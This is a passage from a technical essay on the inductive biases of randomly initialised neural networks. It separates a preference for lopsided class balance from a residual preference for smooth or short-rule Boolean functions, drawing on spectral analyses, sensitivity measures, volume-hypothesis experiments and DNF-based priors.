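Agreement between pairs mixes the effects of class balance and arrangement, but the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function separates them. Code the inputs and outputs as −1 and 1. Every function is then a unique sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of some set of inputs. The degree of a term is the number of inputs in its product. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

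(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The squared coefficients of a Boolean function add up to 1, so we can treat them as weights. The majority vote of three inputs has three quarters of its weight at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3. A function that copies one input has all its weight at degree 1. The average sensitivity is the sum of each degree multiplied by its weight, which is 1.5 for this majority vote.

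The degree-0 coefficient is the average output. If a fraction p of the inputs receives a 1, the square of this coefficient is (1 − 2p)², and the squared coefficients of degrees 1 to n sum to 4p(1 − p). Class balance fixes only these two totals. The arrangement of the ones determines how the second total is divided among the degrees.

If the arrangement is random, every coefficient above degree 0 has the same expected square. With seven inputs there are 127 of them, most at degrees 3 and 4. The label-agreement probabilities for one hidden layer give a very different spectrum:

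| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weight, wide ReLU network | 0.230 | 0.368 | 0.183 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Expected weight, entropy-only prior with the same class balances | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.127 | 0.042 | 0.006 |

Degree 1 receives almost nine times as much weight as it would under the entropy-only prior. The residual bias therefore favors functions that resemble a weighted vote of the inputs.

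### The order of the degrees

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, apply the same expansion to the sum that reaches the output neuron, before thresholding. They show that in an infinitely wide, fully connected network with centered inputs, each coefficient is an independent Gaussian whose variance depends only on its degree. Writing μ_k for the variance of a single coefficient of degree k, they prove that

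μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The covariance of two outputs is a power series in the correlation of the two input vectors, with no negative coefficients. Each power contributes at least as much to the variance for a set of input variables as to the variance for that set with two more variables added. The arcsine that converts correlations into label agreement is also a power series with no negative coefficients, so the expected weights of the thresholded function follow the same ordering.

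The theorem holds for any activation function, but it is weak. It does not compare odd degrees with even ones, and it allows the variances above degree 0 to all be equal, as they would be under an entropy-only prior. So it rules out a residual bias that favors degree 4 over degree 2, or degree 5 over degree 3, but does not prove that a residual bias exists.

The size of each bias depends on the network. Yang and Salman calculated the spectrum for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, with the scaled weight variance and the threshold variance both set to 2. The constant part (degree 0) accounted for more than 80 percent of the total variance, so a typical such network is nearly constant. When they sampled 10^4 of these networks with seven inputs and 40 neurons per layer, one function came up in more than 10 percent of draws. This supports the critics, but much of the effect comes from the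 large threshold terms. With one hidden layer and no threshold terms, the degree-0 share before thresholding is 34 percent.

Networks with the S-shaped error function (erf) as their activation show the reverse pattern. Like tanh networks, they compute only odd functions without threshold terms, so all the even-degree variances are zero, including at degree 0. At moderate weight variance, most of the remaining variance is at degree 1. Such a network has no entropy bias but a clear residual bias towards nearly linear functions, so neither bias depends on the other.

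In a separate calculation with 128 inputs, Yang and Salman found the depth at which each degree's share of the variance peaks. For ReLU networks, this depth increases with the degree. So adding layers moves variance from low degrees to higher ones, up to a point, which is consistent with the flattening in the table of label agreement.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured frequencies in random networks with two continuous inputs. Its Fourier score is the average frequency of the components, weighted by their size. The average omits frequency zero, so a large constant part cannot lower the score. Random ReLU networks still scored low at every depth and weight magnitude. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the score rose sharply as depth and weight magnitude increased.

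The ReLU result comes from a different setup than the finding that depth weakens the residual bias, so the two need not conflict. The default weights of Teney and colleagues have a variance of 1 divided by the layer width, and their networks include threshold terms. With this combination, relative differences between pairs of inputs survive at any depth. Grid points in two dimensions can also be much closer together than two seven-bit strings, which delays the flattening further. The score is useful evidence of a preference for smooth functions beyond constants, but for continuous outputs rather than Boolean functions.

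Some spectral measures combine the two biases again. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) studies networks whose neurons communicate through pulses over time. It proves that random networks of this type favor spectrally simple functions, meaning those with little of their weight above some low degree. A constant function has all its weight at degree zero, so the theorem is compatible with a preference for near-constant functions alone.

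### The nearest input with the other label

De Palma and colleagues asked how many bits of an input one must flip before a random network changes its answer. For wide ReLU networks with many inputs, they proved that the nearest input with the other label is, on average, at least

√(n / (2π ln n))

bits away. If one flips bits in random order instead, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n. They estimated it at n/4 or more, and simulations gave about n/3.

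Their heuristic argument starts from the output sum, scaled to variance 1. Without threshold terms, flipping one bit changes the sum by a random amount with variance of about 4/n. After h random flips, the total change has variance 4h/n, which is comparable to the variance of the original sum when h is about n/4. Finding the nearest change of label instead means choosing, at each step, the flip that lowers the sum most. The largest of n Gaussian changes is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so each flip can lower the sum by about √(8 ln n / n). The sum then reaches zero after about √(n / (8 ln n)) flips, which is close to the exact result.

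De Palma and colleagues compare these distances with those for a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, where the nearest input with the other label is one bit away and random flips change the label after two steps on average. But nearly all uniformly drawn functions are balanced, so the comparison does not control for class balance. A constant function has no input with the other label, so a prior full of near-constant functions would also produce large distances.

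Suppose the class balance is fixed and the labels are arranged at random. If a fraction q of all inputs has the opposite label from a given input, the probability that none of that input's n neighbors has it is about (1 − q)^n. For n = 100, this probability is about 10^-30 at q = 0.5, only 0.6 percent at q = 0.05, and 37 percent at q = 0.01. The nearest input with a different label is therefore usually at distance 1, unless the minority label covers no more than about one input in n.

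De Palma and colleagues simulated networks with two hidden ReLU layers, as many neurons per layer as inputs, and no threshold terms. They drew 1,000 networks of each size, picked a random input for each network, and searched exhaustively for the nearest input with the other label. In networks of this depth, all class balances are almost equally likely, so the equal-weight entropy-only prior is the right prior to compare them with. Under that prior, an input and its n neighbors all share a label with probability 2/(n + 2).

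| Inputs | Nearest change at distance 1, random networks | The same, entropy-only prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 96% |
| 100 | 38% | 98% |
| 150 | 29% | 99% |

Near-constant functions cannot explain the difference. With 100 inputs, 62 percent of the sampled inputs had no neighbor with the other label, but only about 2 percent of wide networks with two hidden layers give the same answer to at least 99 percent of inputs. Most of these networks use both labels often but rarely give neighboring inputs different labels. This is strong evidence of a residual bias, and the evidence does not depend on LZ complexity or on functions recurring in a sample.

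The theorem is less informative for small systems. With seven inputs, the formula gives 0.76, less than the minimum possible distance of 1, and the simulations matched the predicted growth only from about 100 inputs. The result also doesn't show a bias toward simple functions in general. De Palma and colleagues note that functions with large distances have short descriptions, but that parity has a short description without having a large distance.

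### Sensitivity corrected for class balance

Average sensitivity has the same weakness as the uncorrected distance, because a function with few ones has low sensitivity wherever those ones are. We can correct for this by dividing average sensitivity by its expected value when the same labels are arranged randomly. If a table of N = 2^n rows has t ones in random places, any two rows have different labels with probability 2t(N − t)/(N(N − 1)). The expected average sensitivity is n times this probability.

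| Function on seven inputs | Average sensitivity | Expected for the same t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in the table | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| AND of two inputs, ignoring the other five | 1 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| Value of a single input | 1 | 3.53 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 2.19 | 3.53 | 0.62 |
| Parity | 7 | 3.53 | 1.98 |

A ratio below 1 means neighbors agree more often than expected from class balance alone. The function with a single 1 has by far the lowest raw sensitivity in the table, but its ratio is exactly 1 because its sensitivity is the same wherever the 1 is placed. The ratio is undefined for constant functions.

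Functions with very few ones cannot have a ratio much below 1. With two ones on seven inputs, the lowest possible ratio is 0.86. Averaging the ratio over a sample full of such functions would therefore hide a strong preference among more balanced functions. Dividing the sample's average sensitivity by its average expected sensitivity reduces this problem by giving balanced functions more influence. The last column of the depth table lists the results for wide ReLU networks, which are 0.58 with one hidden layer and 0.80 with ten.

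### Random transformers and recurrent networks

The infinite-width calculations concern plain feed-forward networks. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured sensitivity in two other architectures, transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes all positions of a sequence together and combines them with a mechanism called attention. An LSTM is recurrent, meaning it reads one position at a time and updates an internal memory.

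They fed bit strings, mostly of length 20, to untrained networks with a binary output. For each configuration, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks and estimated the average sensitivity divided by the string length. This ratio is close to 1/2 for a random Boolean function. For strings longer than 10 bits, each estimate used 10,000 sampled strings.

When the weights were uniform between −10 and 10, or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but still less so than random functions. With Xavier initialization, which is closer to practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat less. The difference between them therefore depends largely on unusually large weights.

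Under uniform sampling, more layers made high sensitivity more likely in both architectures, but the sensitivity of even 12-layer transformers was far more concentrated at low values than that of one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers were less sensitive when they were wider or the strings were longer, while LSTMs remained quite sensitive at lengths of up to 200. Bhattamishra and colleagues are unsure of the cause, but they observed that attention in their random transformers behaved much like "hard" attention, which selects positions outright instead of blending them. Theoretical results show that transformers with hard attention can compute only functions with low average sensitivity.

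These measurements do not separate the two biases, because Bhattamishra and colleagues neither excluded lopsided functions nor corrected for them. If a network outputs 1 on 5 percent of strings, randomly arranged labels would give a normalized sensitivity of 0.095, far below 1/2. The lowest values must come from lopsided functions, because a balanced function of 20 bits cannot have a normalized sensitivity below 0.05. A value of 0.01 would mean that at least about 95 percent of strings receive the same output.

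They measured entropy separately, on 200,000 random networks with seven-bit inputs, and plotted it against sensitivity. But to show how much of the difference between transformers and LSTMs is residual bias, they would need the distribution of sensitivity at fixed class balance, or the ratio of each network's sensitivity to that of the same labels arranged randomly. This correction would need no extra sampling, because the 10,000 strings used to measure a network's sensitivity also give an estimate of its class balance.

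In later work on transformers, Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 sequences. The sequences were relatively simple. Replacing the activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. However, a sequence that repeats one token is as compressible as a constant truth table, so a low average could reflect constant output or more interesting patterns. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies trained models and argues that a preference for low sensitivity makes transformers worse at learning Boolean functions from noisy inputs. One would expect a residual bias to have this effect, but the paper does not measure such a bias in random transformers.

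## Learning targets whose classes are equally common

Wide networks favor functions that treat similar inputs alike, but this preference could be too weak to affect learning. Targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros can test this. A learner with an entropy-only prior does no better than chance on them, because balanced training data don't favor either answer. If a trained network does better, either its prior has a residual bias or the training algorithm contributes to the improvement.

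### How probable a target has to be

A bound from learning theory gives a rough idea of how large a prior probability must be to matter. Mingard, Rees and colleagues state it in the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* and credit it to David McAllester. Suppose a learner sees m random examples and picks a function f that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the error of f is at most

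(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A function with error ε fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε equals the bound, e^(−εm) equals δ × P(f). These values add up to δ over all functions, so the chance that any function whose error exceeds its bound fits the data is at most δ.

If the learner picks the most probable function that fits the examples, its choice is at least as probable as the target, so the target's probability can go into the formula. The table below does this for seven inputs, with 64 examples drawn with replacement and δ = 0.05.

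| Target and prior | P(f) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant function, entropy-only prior | 8 × 10^-3 | 0.12 |
| Copy of one input, single neuron with uniform weights | 1.6 × 10^-6 | 0.26 |
| Any balanced function, entropy-only prior | 3 × 10^-40 | 1.47 |

Because some examples repeat, 64 draws cover only about 50 of the 128 rows. A learner that memorizes those rows and guesses the rest gets about 30 percent of the whole table wrong. The bound guarantees a lower error than that only if the target's prior probability is at least 8 × 10^-8, or about eight appearances in 10^8 random networks. Under the entropy-only prior, a balanced function's probability is 32 orders of magnitude too low. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a network can also do well by finding a function that agrees with the target on most rows.

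### The 2018 experiment with 64 ones

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on seven-input targets with an entropy of 1. Each training set had 64 examples drawn with replacement, and they measured the error over all 128 possible inputs. For Boolean targets, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) often failed to fit every example, so they used a variant that keeps a running score of recent mistakes on each example and trains on the hardest ones more often.

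The error varied considerably between targets and tended to rise with both LZ complexity and generalization complexity, which is based on how often the output changes when one or two input bits flip. On some balanced targets with low LZ complexity, the network generalized better than an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all functions that fit the data. An entropy-only learner would have an error of about 0.30 on every one of these targets, so an entropy bias explains neither the variation nor the improvement.

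The main weakness of the experiment is its choice of targets. In the accompanying experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues generated targets by giving the network random weights, and they describe no separate procedure for the balanced ones. If they used the same method, the network was learning functions of a kind it already tended to compute. The test would then strongly favor the network, and the result would be little evidence of how well the network's bias suits useful tasks.

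But this circularity does not undermine the case for a residual bias. If the network's prior were entropy-only, balanced functions generated from random weights would be tables with no pattern, and no training algorithm could predict their unseen rows better than chance on average. So if the targets did come from random weights, predicting their unseen rows better than chance is evidence about the prior, even though the experiment involves training.

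Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on truly random targets, and its error was at least as high as the unbiased learner's. They expected this from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every algorithm gets half of the unseen rows wrong on average across all possible targets. Nearly all random targets are close to balanced, so class balance can't explain why the network learned some balanced targets but not these.

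The experiment does not show what kind of structure helped. Because the two complexity measures are correlated, either a preference for smooth functions or a preference for short descriptions could produce this result.

### Changing the prior

A trained network's success might come from the training algorithm instead of the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) tests this by changing the prior while keeping the task and algorithm the same. The main experiments use tanh networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons, and vary σ_w, the standard deviation of the initial weights after scaling for layer width, from 1 to 8.

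At σ_w = 1 the prior resembles that of a ReLU network. Larger values of σ_w push the network into the chaotic regime described earlier, where the bias toward simple functions weakens.

At σ_w = 8 the prior is still far from uniform. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor, so a random network nearly always computes a complex one. At σ_w = 1 the two effects roughly cancel, so the total probability is spread almost evenly over the levels of LZ complexity.

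The researchers trained networks on 64 rows of a target's truth table and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random initializations. Networks with σ_w = 8 generalized significantly worse than those with σ_w = 1 on simpler targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. With σ_w = 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, while networks with σ_w = 8 typically found functions more complex than the target.

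To check whether the prior could account for this, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions without simulating any training:

1. Estimate P(K), the total prior probability of all functions with LZ complexity K, from random networks.
2. For each K, find the five functions that agree best with the target. If such a function has error ε, the probability that it fits m random examples is about (1 − ε)^m. Average this over the five.
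3. Multiply the average by P(K), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The second step penalizes errors heavily. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 1 of the 128 rows has a 61 percent chance of fitting them all, but one that is wrong on 16 rows has only a 0.02 percent chance.

The prediction captured the main trends for three targets, several training set sizes, and both values of σ_w. It made little difference whether the prediction used the single best function or the best 50 at each complexity. The agreement is good evidence that the prior strongly influences what training finds.

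This result is weaker evidence of a residual bias, because the article selects its targets by LZ complexity and reports no experiment with class balance held fixed. Changing σ_w changes both the preference for lopsided outputs and the residual bias. With small weights, a deep tanh network tends to give every input the same output, while in the chaotic limit all functions are equally likely and nearly all of them are close to balanced. If a simple target had few ones, a stronger preference for lopsided outputs could explain why the networks with σ_w = 1 learned it better.

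The same calculation could provide a sharp test if the target were both simple and balanced. It assumes that the functions closest to the target receive a typical share of the probability at their level of complexity. Under an entropy-only prior, that assumption would be badly wrong for such a target, because near-constant functions would have almost all the probability at low complexity. If the prediction succeeded anyway, class balance could not explain its success.

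The supplement includes some balanced targets, though it doesn't present them as a control. Mingard, Rees and colleagues list four targets with five inputs. Three of them have 16 ones in their 32 rows: a copy of one input, a function that returns 1 when the last two inputs are equal, and parity. They report that a trained network can do worse than chance on parity. The fourth target, chosen as an example of a complex function, has 21 ones. An entropy bias would therefore favor the complex target over the simple targets.

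In another passage, they consider a learner restricted to seven-input functions with exactly 32 ones. They point out that this restriction alone should let the learner beat chance, although the class contains both very simple functions and tables with no pattern. Always answering 0, for example, would be right on three quarters of the 128 rows. They use this case to discuss what Occam's razor means in machine learning and don't test a network on it.

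The article's image experiments come closer to a control, because the ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10 and nearly so in MNIST. The networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 MNIST images until they fitted all of them, and test error rose with σ_w and with depth. An entropy-only learner would be right about 10 percent of the time on such a task, however strongly it favored outputs dominated by one class. The rise in test error must therefore come from a weaker residual bias or a change in how training works. The experiment can't separate the two, because larger initial weights can affect both.

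### The probability of the correct labels before training

Researchers can also calculate the prior's preference on a balanced task without training a network. Valle Pérez and colleagues did so for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They merged the first five classes of each dataset into one class and the last five into another, so the two new classes were about equally common.

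Their aim was a bound on the test error of trained networks. It depends on P(S), the probability that a random network gives every image in the training set S its correct label. For m images,

error ≤ 1 − exp(−(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)).

With 10,000 images, the term containing δ is negligible, so one minus the bound is almost exactly the 10,000th root of P(S). This root is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the prior gives to each correct label when the labels are revealed one at a time. For an entropy-only prior and two equally common classes, it is 0.50. The last column of this table is calculated from the published bounds.

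| Task | Network | Test error after training | Bound | Typical probability of a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.48 |

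The residual bias is very large on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the prior makes the correct set of 10,000 labels more than 10^2,000 times as likely as an entropy-only prior would.

The CIFAR-10 results are much less clear. The convolutional network's prior is only slightly better than an entropy-only prior, and the fully connected network's is slightly worse. Yet the trained fully connected network labels about two thirds of new images correctly. Both results can hold because a learner can favor the right label on most images and still have a low average probability if it is too confident when it is wrong. The training algorithm might also add something that the prior lacks.

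Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the calculation after randomizing some of the training labels. The two classes stayed about equally common, so an entropy-only prior would give the altered labels about the same probability as the originals. Instead, the calculated P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomized more labels. This is direct evidence that the prior distinguishes real labels from random ones even when class balance is about the same.

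All these probabilities are approximations, calculated for infinitely wide networks with a numerical method that, according to Valle Pérez and colleagues, appears to overestimate probabilities. They also depend on the variance of the random weights. When the researchers used the much smaller variances they measured in trained networks, every bound rose above 0.50, even for unaltered labels. This calculation therefore finds a large residual bias only for some weight distributions.

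### Drawing random weights until they fit

Another way to take the training algorithm out of the comparison is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a seven-input network and 32 training examples. For most functions in the sample, the probability of getting the function this way was very similar to the probability that SGD found it. But the paper describes the target only as relatively simple, so the comparison links training to the prior without showing whether the prior favors structured functions or only near-constant ones.

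This procedure directly tests the entropy-only prior on images whose classes are equally common. It uses no optimizer, so if random networks that fit the training images also label new images better than chance, the prior must have a residual bias.

Interest in such experiments grew after Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2023. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that generalize badly. The special properties of SGD would then be a secondary reason that trained networks generalize.

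Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe conflicting later results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein drew random weights for tasks with two classes and at most 32 training images, and found that these networks generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. They attributed the more favorable earlier findings to the choice of initialization and loss normalization. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes with much larger training sets. In many of their examples, typical networks with low training loss generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, or better. But in one case the advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

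Guessing networks at random is impractical for larger training sets. If a network's labels were independent and uniformly random, about one draw in four billion would fit 32 images with two classes, and one in 10^600 would fit 600 images with ten classes. A structured prior improves these odds, but not enough to make guessing feasible.

Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting extremely rare states. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and no threshold terms. The goal was to estimate g, the number of weight settings with a given pair of training and test accuracies:

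1. Start from some setting of the weights and propose flipping a few of them, usually between three and nine.
2. If the new pair of accuracies has a lower estimated g than the current pair, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with probability g(current)/g(new).
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor greater than 1, which makes it less likely to return.
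4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is very close to 1.

Common pairs get large estimates, which offset their greater number of weight settings, so the final values of g are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues then looked only at weight settings that fit every training image and found the test accuracy with the highest count. Nearly all random networks that fit the data would have a test accuracy close to this value. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

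The experiments used three small convolutional architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes equally represented in the training set. The table gives the range of test accuracies across the three architectures.

| Dataset | Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5–30.9% | 55.2–59.5% | 25.7–30.2 |
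| MNIST | 300 | 66.6–70.5% | 78.8–84.1% | 8.3–16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 72.9–77.1% | 85.5–89.0% | 11.9–13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7–33.4% | 53.6–61.2% | 21.2–27.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.5–62.1% | 72.8–77.5% | 11.3–15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 65.6–68.1% | 71.0–79.6% | 5.4–11.5 |

An entropy-only prior would give 10 percent accuracy in every row. The random networks reached about 30 percent with only three training images per class, and about 75 percent on MNIST with 60 per class. These networks therefore do not have an entropy-only prior, and their residual bias is large enough to raise accuracy well above 10 percent.

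The training algorithm also matters, especially when data are scarce. With the basic architecture and 30 MNIST images, random weights improve on chance by 38 percent as much as gradient descent does. With 600 images, the figure is 83 percent.

Pakman and colleagues argue that the size of the training set explains the conflict between the earlier studies. The evidence is strong between 30 and 300 images, where the advantage of gradient-based training shrank for every architecture and dataset, with both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight of the twelve comparisons and grew in the other four. At 600 images, gradient descent was still at least five points better, so the experiment doesn't reach the point, reported by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, where random networks match trained ones.

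The studies' findings also differ on the effect of network size. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks improved the results of SGD but not of random sampling, while in Pakman and colleagues' study, random sampling did better with the wider network in five of six cases. Depth had a negative effect overall in the earlier study and mixed effects in the later one. Pakman and colleagues suspect that these differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

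Unlike typical networks, theirs allow only two possible values for each weight, and they caution against applying the results directly to large models. All three architectures also contain a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so builds in some knowledge about pictures. A preference for giving similar images the same label would be enough to beat chance here, even without a preference for functions with short descriptions.

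### When one class is much rarer

A bias toward low-entropy functions should help most when one answer is much more common than the other. Mingard and colleagues tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier by shifting the output neuron's threshold term. The shift adds the same constant to the output neuron's sum for every input, so before thresholding it changes only the constant part of the prior and not the differences between inputs. The fixed-entropy experiment removes the influence of class balance, while this one changes the prior's preference about class balance and leaves most of its other structure unchanged.

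They labeled one class 0 and all others 1. On MNIST, which has ten digits, a network that always answers 1 is right about 90 percent of the time. They also used a version of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, with 47 equally common classes. There, the same constant answer is right about 98 percent of the time. The training sets had 100 images for MNIST and 500 for EMNIST, so each contained about ten images of the rare class. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks until the networks fitted all the training images, and averaged the results over ten runs.

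Shifts toward the common label tended to raise test accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a network can raise it by ignoring the rare class, as an entropy-only learner would.

Mingard and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of the rare class a network recognizes once its output threshold is set so that it classifies 99 percent of the common class correctly. This adjustment cancels any advantage from simply outputting 1 more often. In two of the experiments, this measure followed accuracy quite closely as the shift changed. For the fully connected tanh network, a positive shift improved both. The shift therefore sometimes helped the network tell the classes apart, beyond matching their frequencies. This may be because the other weights no longer have to produce the right average output and can adapt more to the differences between images.

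Mingard and colleagues did not test the same shifts on a task with equally common classes. If the benefit comes from matching the prior to the class frequencies, it should disappear on such a task.

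## Parity and rule length: which balanced functions are favored

To do better than chance on balanced targets, a learner has to favor some balanced functions over others. It might favor structure in general, giving more probability to any function with a short rule. Or it might only favor smooth functions that depend on few inputs, which also tend to have short rules. Either preference would favor a function that copies a single input, but only the first would favor parity, because parity has a short rule but flipping any one input changes its output.

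### Rules as lists of conditions

To compare functions by rule length, we need a fixed language for writing rules. The usual choice for Boolean functions is disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of conditions where the output is 1 if any condition is met. Each condition requires certain inputs to be 1 and others to be 0. For example, the XOR of two inputs has the conditions "the first is 1 and the second is 0" and "the first is 0 and the second is 1".

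The three balanced functions on seven inputs need very different numbers of conditions:

- Copying a single input takes one condition, that this input is 1.
- The majority vote takes 35, one for each way to choose four inputs that must all be 1.
- Parity takes 64, one for each row of the truth table with an odd number of 1s, since no two of these rows can be merged.

We can also count the individual requirements, called literals. The shortest list has 1 literal for the copied input, 140 for the majority vote and 448 for parity, which is the maximum for seven inputs. Below, "DNF length" means the number of literals in the shortest list.

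Near-constant functions score low on this measure, as they do on the other complexity measures. For example, the AND of all seven inputs needs one condition with seven literals. An apparent preference for short lists could therefore be a preference for lopsided outputs.

### A network made of conditions

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network whose weights correspond one-to-one to DNF formulas. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

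The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which checks one condition on the inputs. Each weight in that layer is 1 if the input must be 1, −1 if it must be 0, and 0 if it can be either. The threshold term is fixed at 1 minus the number of positive weights, so the neuron's sum is 1 if the condition holds and at most 0 otherwise. For example, the sum for "the first input is 1 and the third is 0" is x₁ − x₃. The output neuron returns 1 if any condition holds, and a single extra switch can negate the output. With seven inputs, 64 hidden neurons are enough to compute every function, because either the ones or the zeros fill at most 64 of the truth table's 128 rows.

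Each non-zero weight in the hidden layer represents one literal, so the DNF length of a function is the smallest number of non-zero hidden weights with which the network can compute it. Since these weights are all −1, 0 or 1, this is also the smallest possible sum of their squares, the quantity that weight decay penalizes.

To sample the prior, Mingard drew each hidden weight uniformly from the three values and set the negation switch by a coin flip. With four inputs, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. Probability fell roughly exponentially with DNF length, and functions of the same length varied little in probability compared with the overall range. The relation with LZ complexity was much weaker. With five and seven inputs, the sample covered only a small part of the range, but an exponential upper bound still described it well.

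The fit is much closer than with LZ complexity, but the plots combine functions with different numbers of ones, and this prior has an extreme entropy bias. With seven inputs, a given input vector satisfies a random condition with probability 127/2,187, or about 6 percent. The chance that it satisfies none of 64 conditions is 2 percent, so a random network gives nearly all inputs the same output. As the hidden layer grows, the probability concentrates entirely on the constant functions. Mingard notes that ordinary networks on Boolean data do not depend on width in this way.

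Because of this entropy bias, DNF length can be a very poor predictor of the prior when functions have different values of t. A network that copies one input without negating the list needs every non-empty condition to require that input to be 1, which happens with probability 1/3 per neuron. The prior of the copy function is therefore at most about 3 × 10^-31. The AND of all seven inputs has a prior of at least 2 × 10^-13, even counting only the networks that contain all seven conditions of the form "this input is 0" and negate the list. The AND is thus more than 10^17 times as likely as the copy function, although it has seven literals and the copy function has one.

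### Rule length at fixed class balance

A network with four inputs and eight hidden neurons is small enough that we can count exactly how many weight settings compute a given function. The table gives the results for six functions, each with eight ones in its 16-row truth table. The selector returns the second input if the first is 1, and the third input otherwise. The probabilities are calculated from the definition of the prior, and the last one in the table agrees with the value in the thesis.

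| Balanced function of four inputs | Inputs that matter | DNF length | Average sensitivity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a single input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^-4 |
| Selector | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 9.4 × 10^-6 |
| Majority of three inputs | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.2 × 10^-6 |
| XOR of two inputs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 × 10^-6 |
| Parity of three inputs | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3.1 × 10^-8 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 32 | 4 | 2.2 × 10^-11 |

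The first function is almost six million times as likely as the last, whereas a prior that depended only on entropy would give all six the same probability. The bias that entropy doesn't explain is therefore large, and DNF length predicts much of it.

Average sensitivity predicts the order better than list length does. The selector and the XOR have equally short lists, but the selector has lower average sensitivity and is 3.3 times as likely. The majority of three has a longer list than the XOR and depends on more inputs, yet it is 2.5 times as likely. The selector and the majority have the same average sensitivity, and the selector, which has the shorter list, is only 1.3 times as likely as the majority.

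This is because, if the list isn't negated, each random condition can hold only in rows where the function outputs 1. A condition that leaves out one input holds in two neighboring rows, so it is allowed only if both contain a 1. Functions whose ones lie next to each other therefore allow many more conditions. At fixed t, average sensitivity determines the exact number of neighboring pairs of ones. Although this network consists of explicit rules, much of its apparent preference for short rules comes from smoothness.

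Six functions are a small sample, but the thesis shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In its plots for four inputs, parities of some of the inputs have lower probabilities than lopsided functions of the same DNF length. Mingard also derives that, when the network is large, the log probability of a parity of k inputs falls in proportion to k. The parity's DNF length, k × 2^(k−1), grows much faster, so DNF length ranks the parities correctly but does not predict how much their probabilities drop.

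### The least probable balanced function

With seven inputs and 64 hidden neurons, parity has a prior probability of 64!/3^448, or about 2 × 10^-125. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39.

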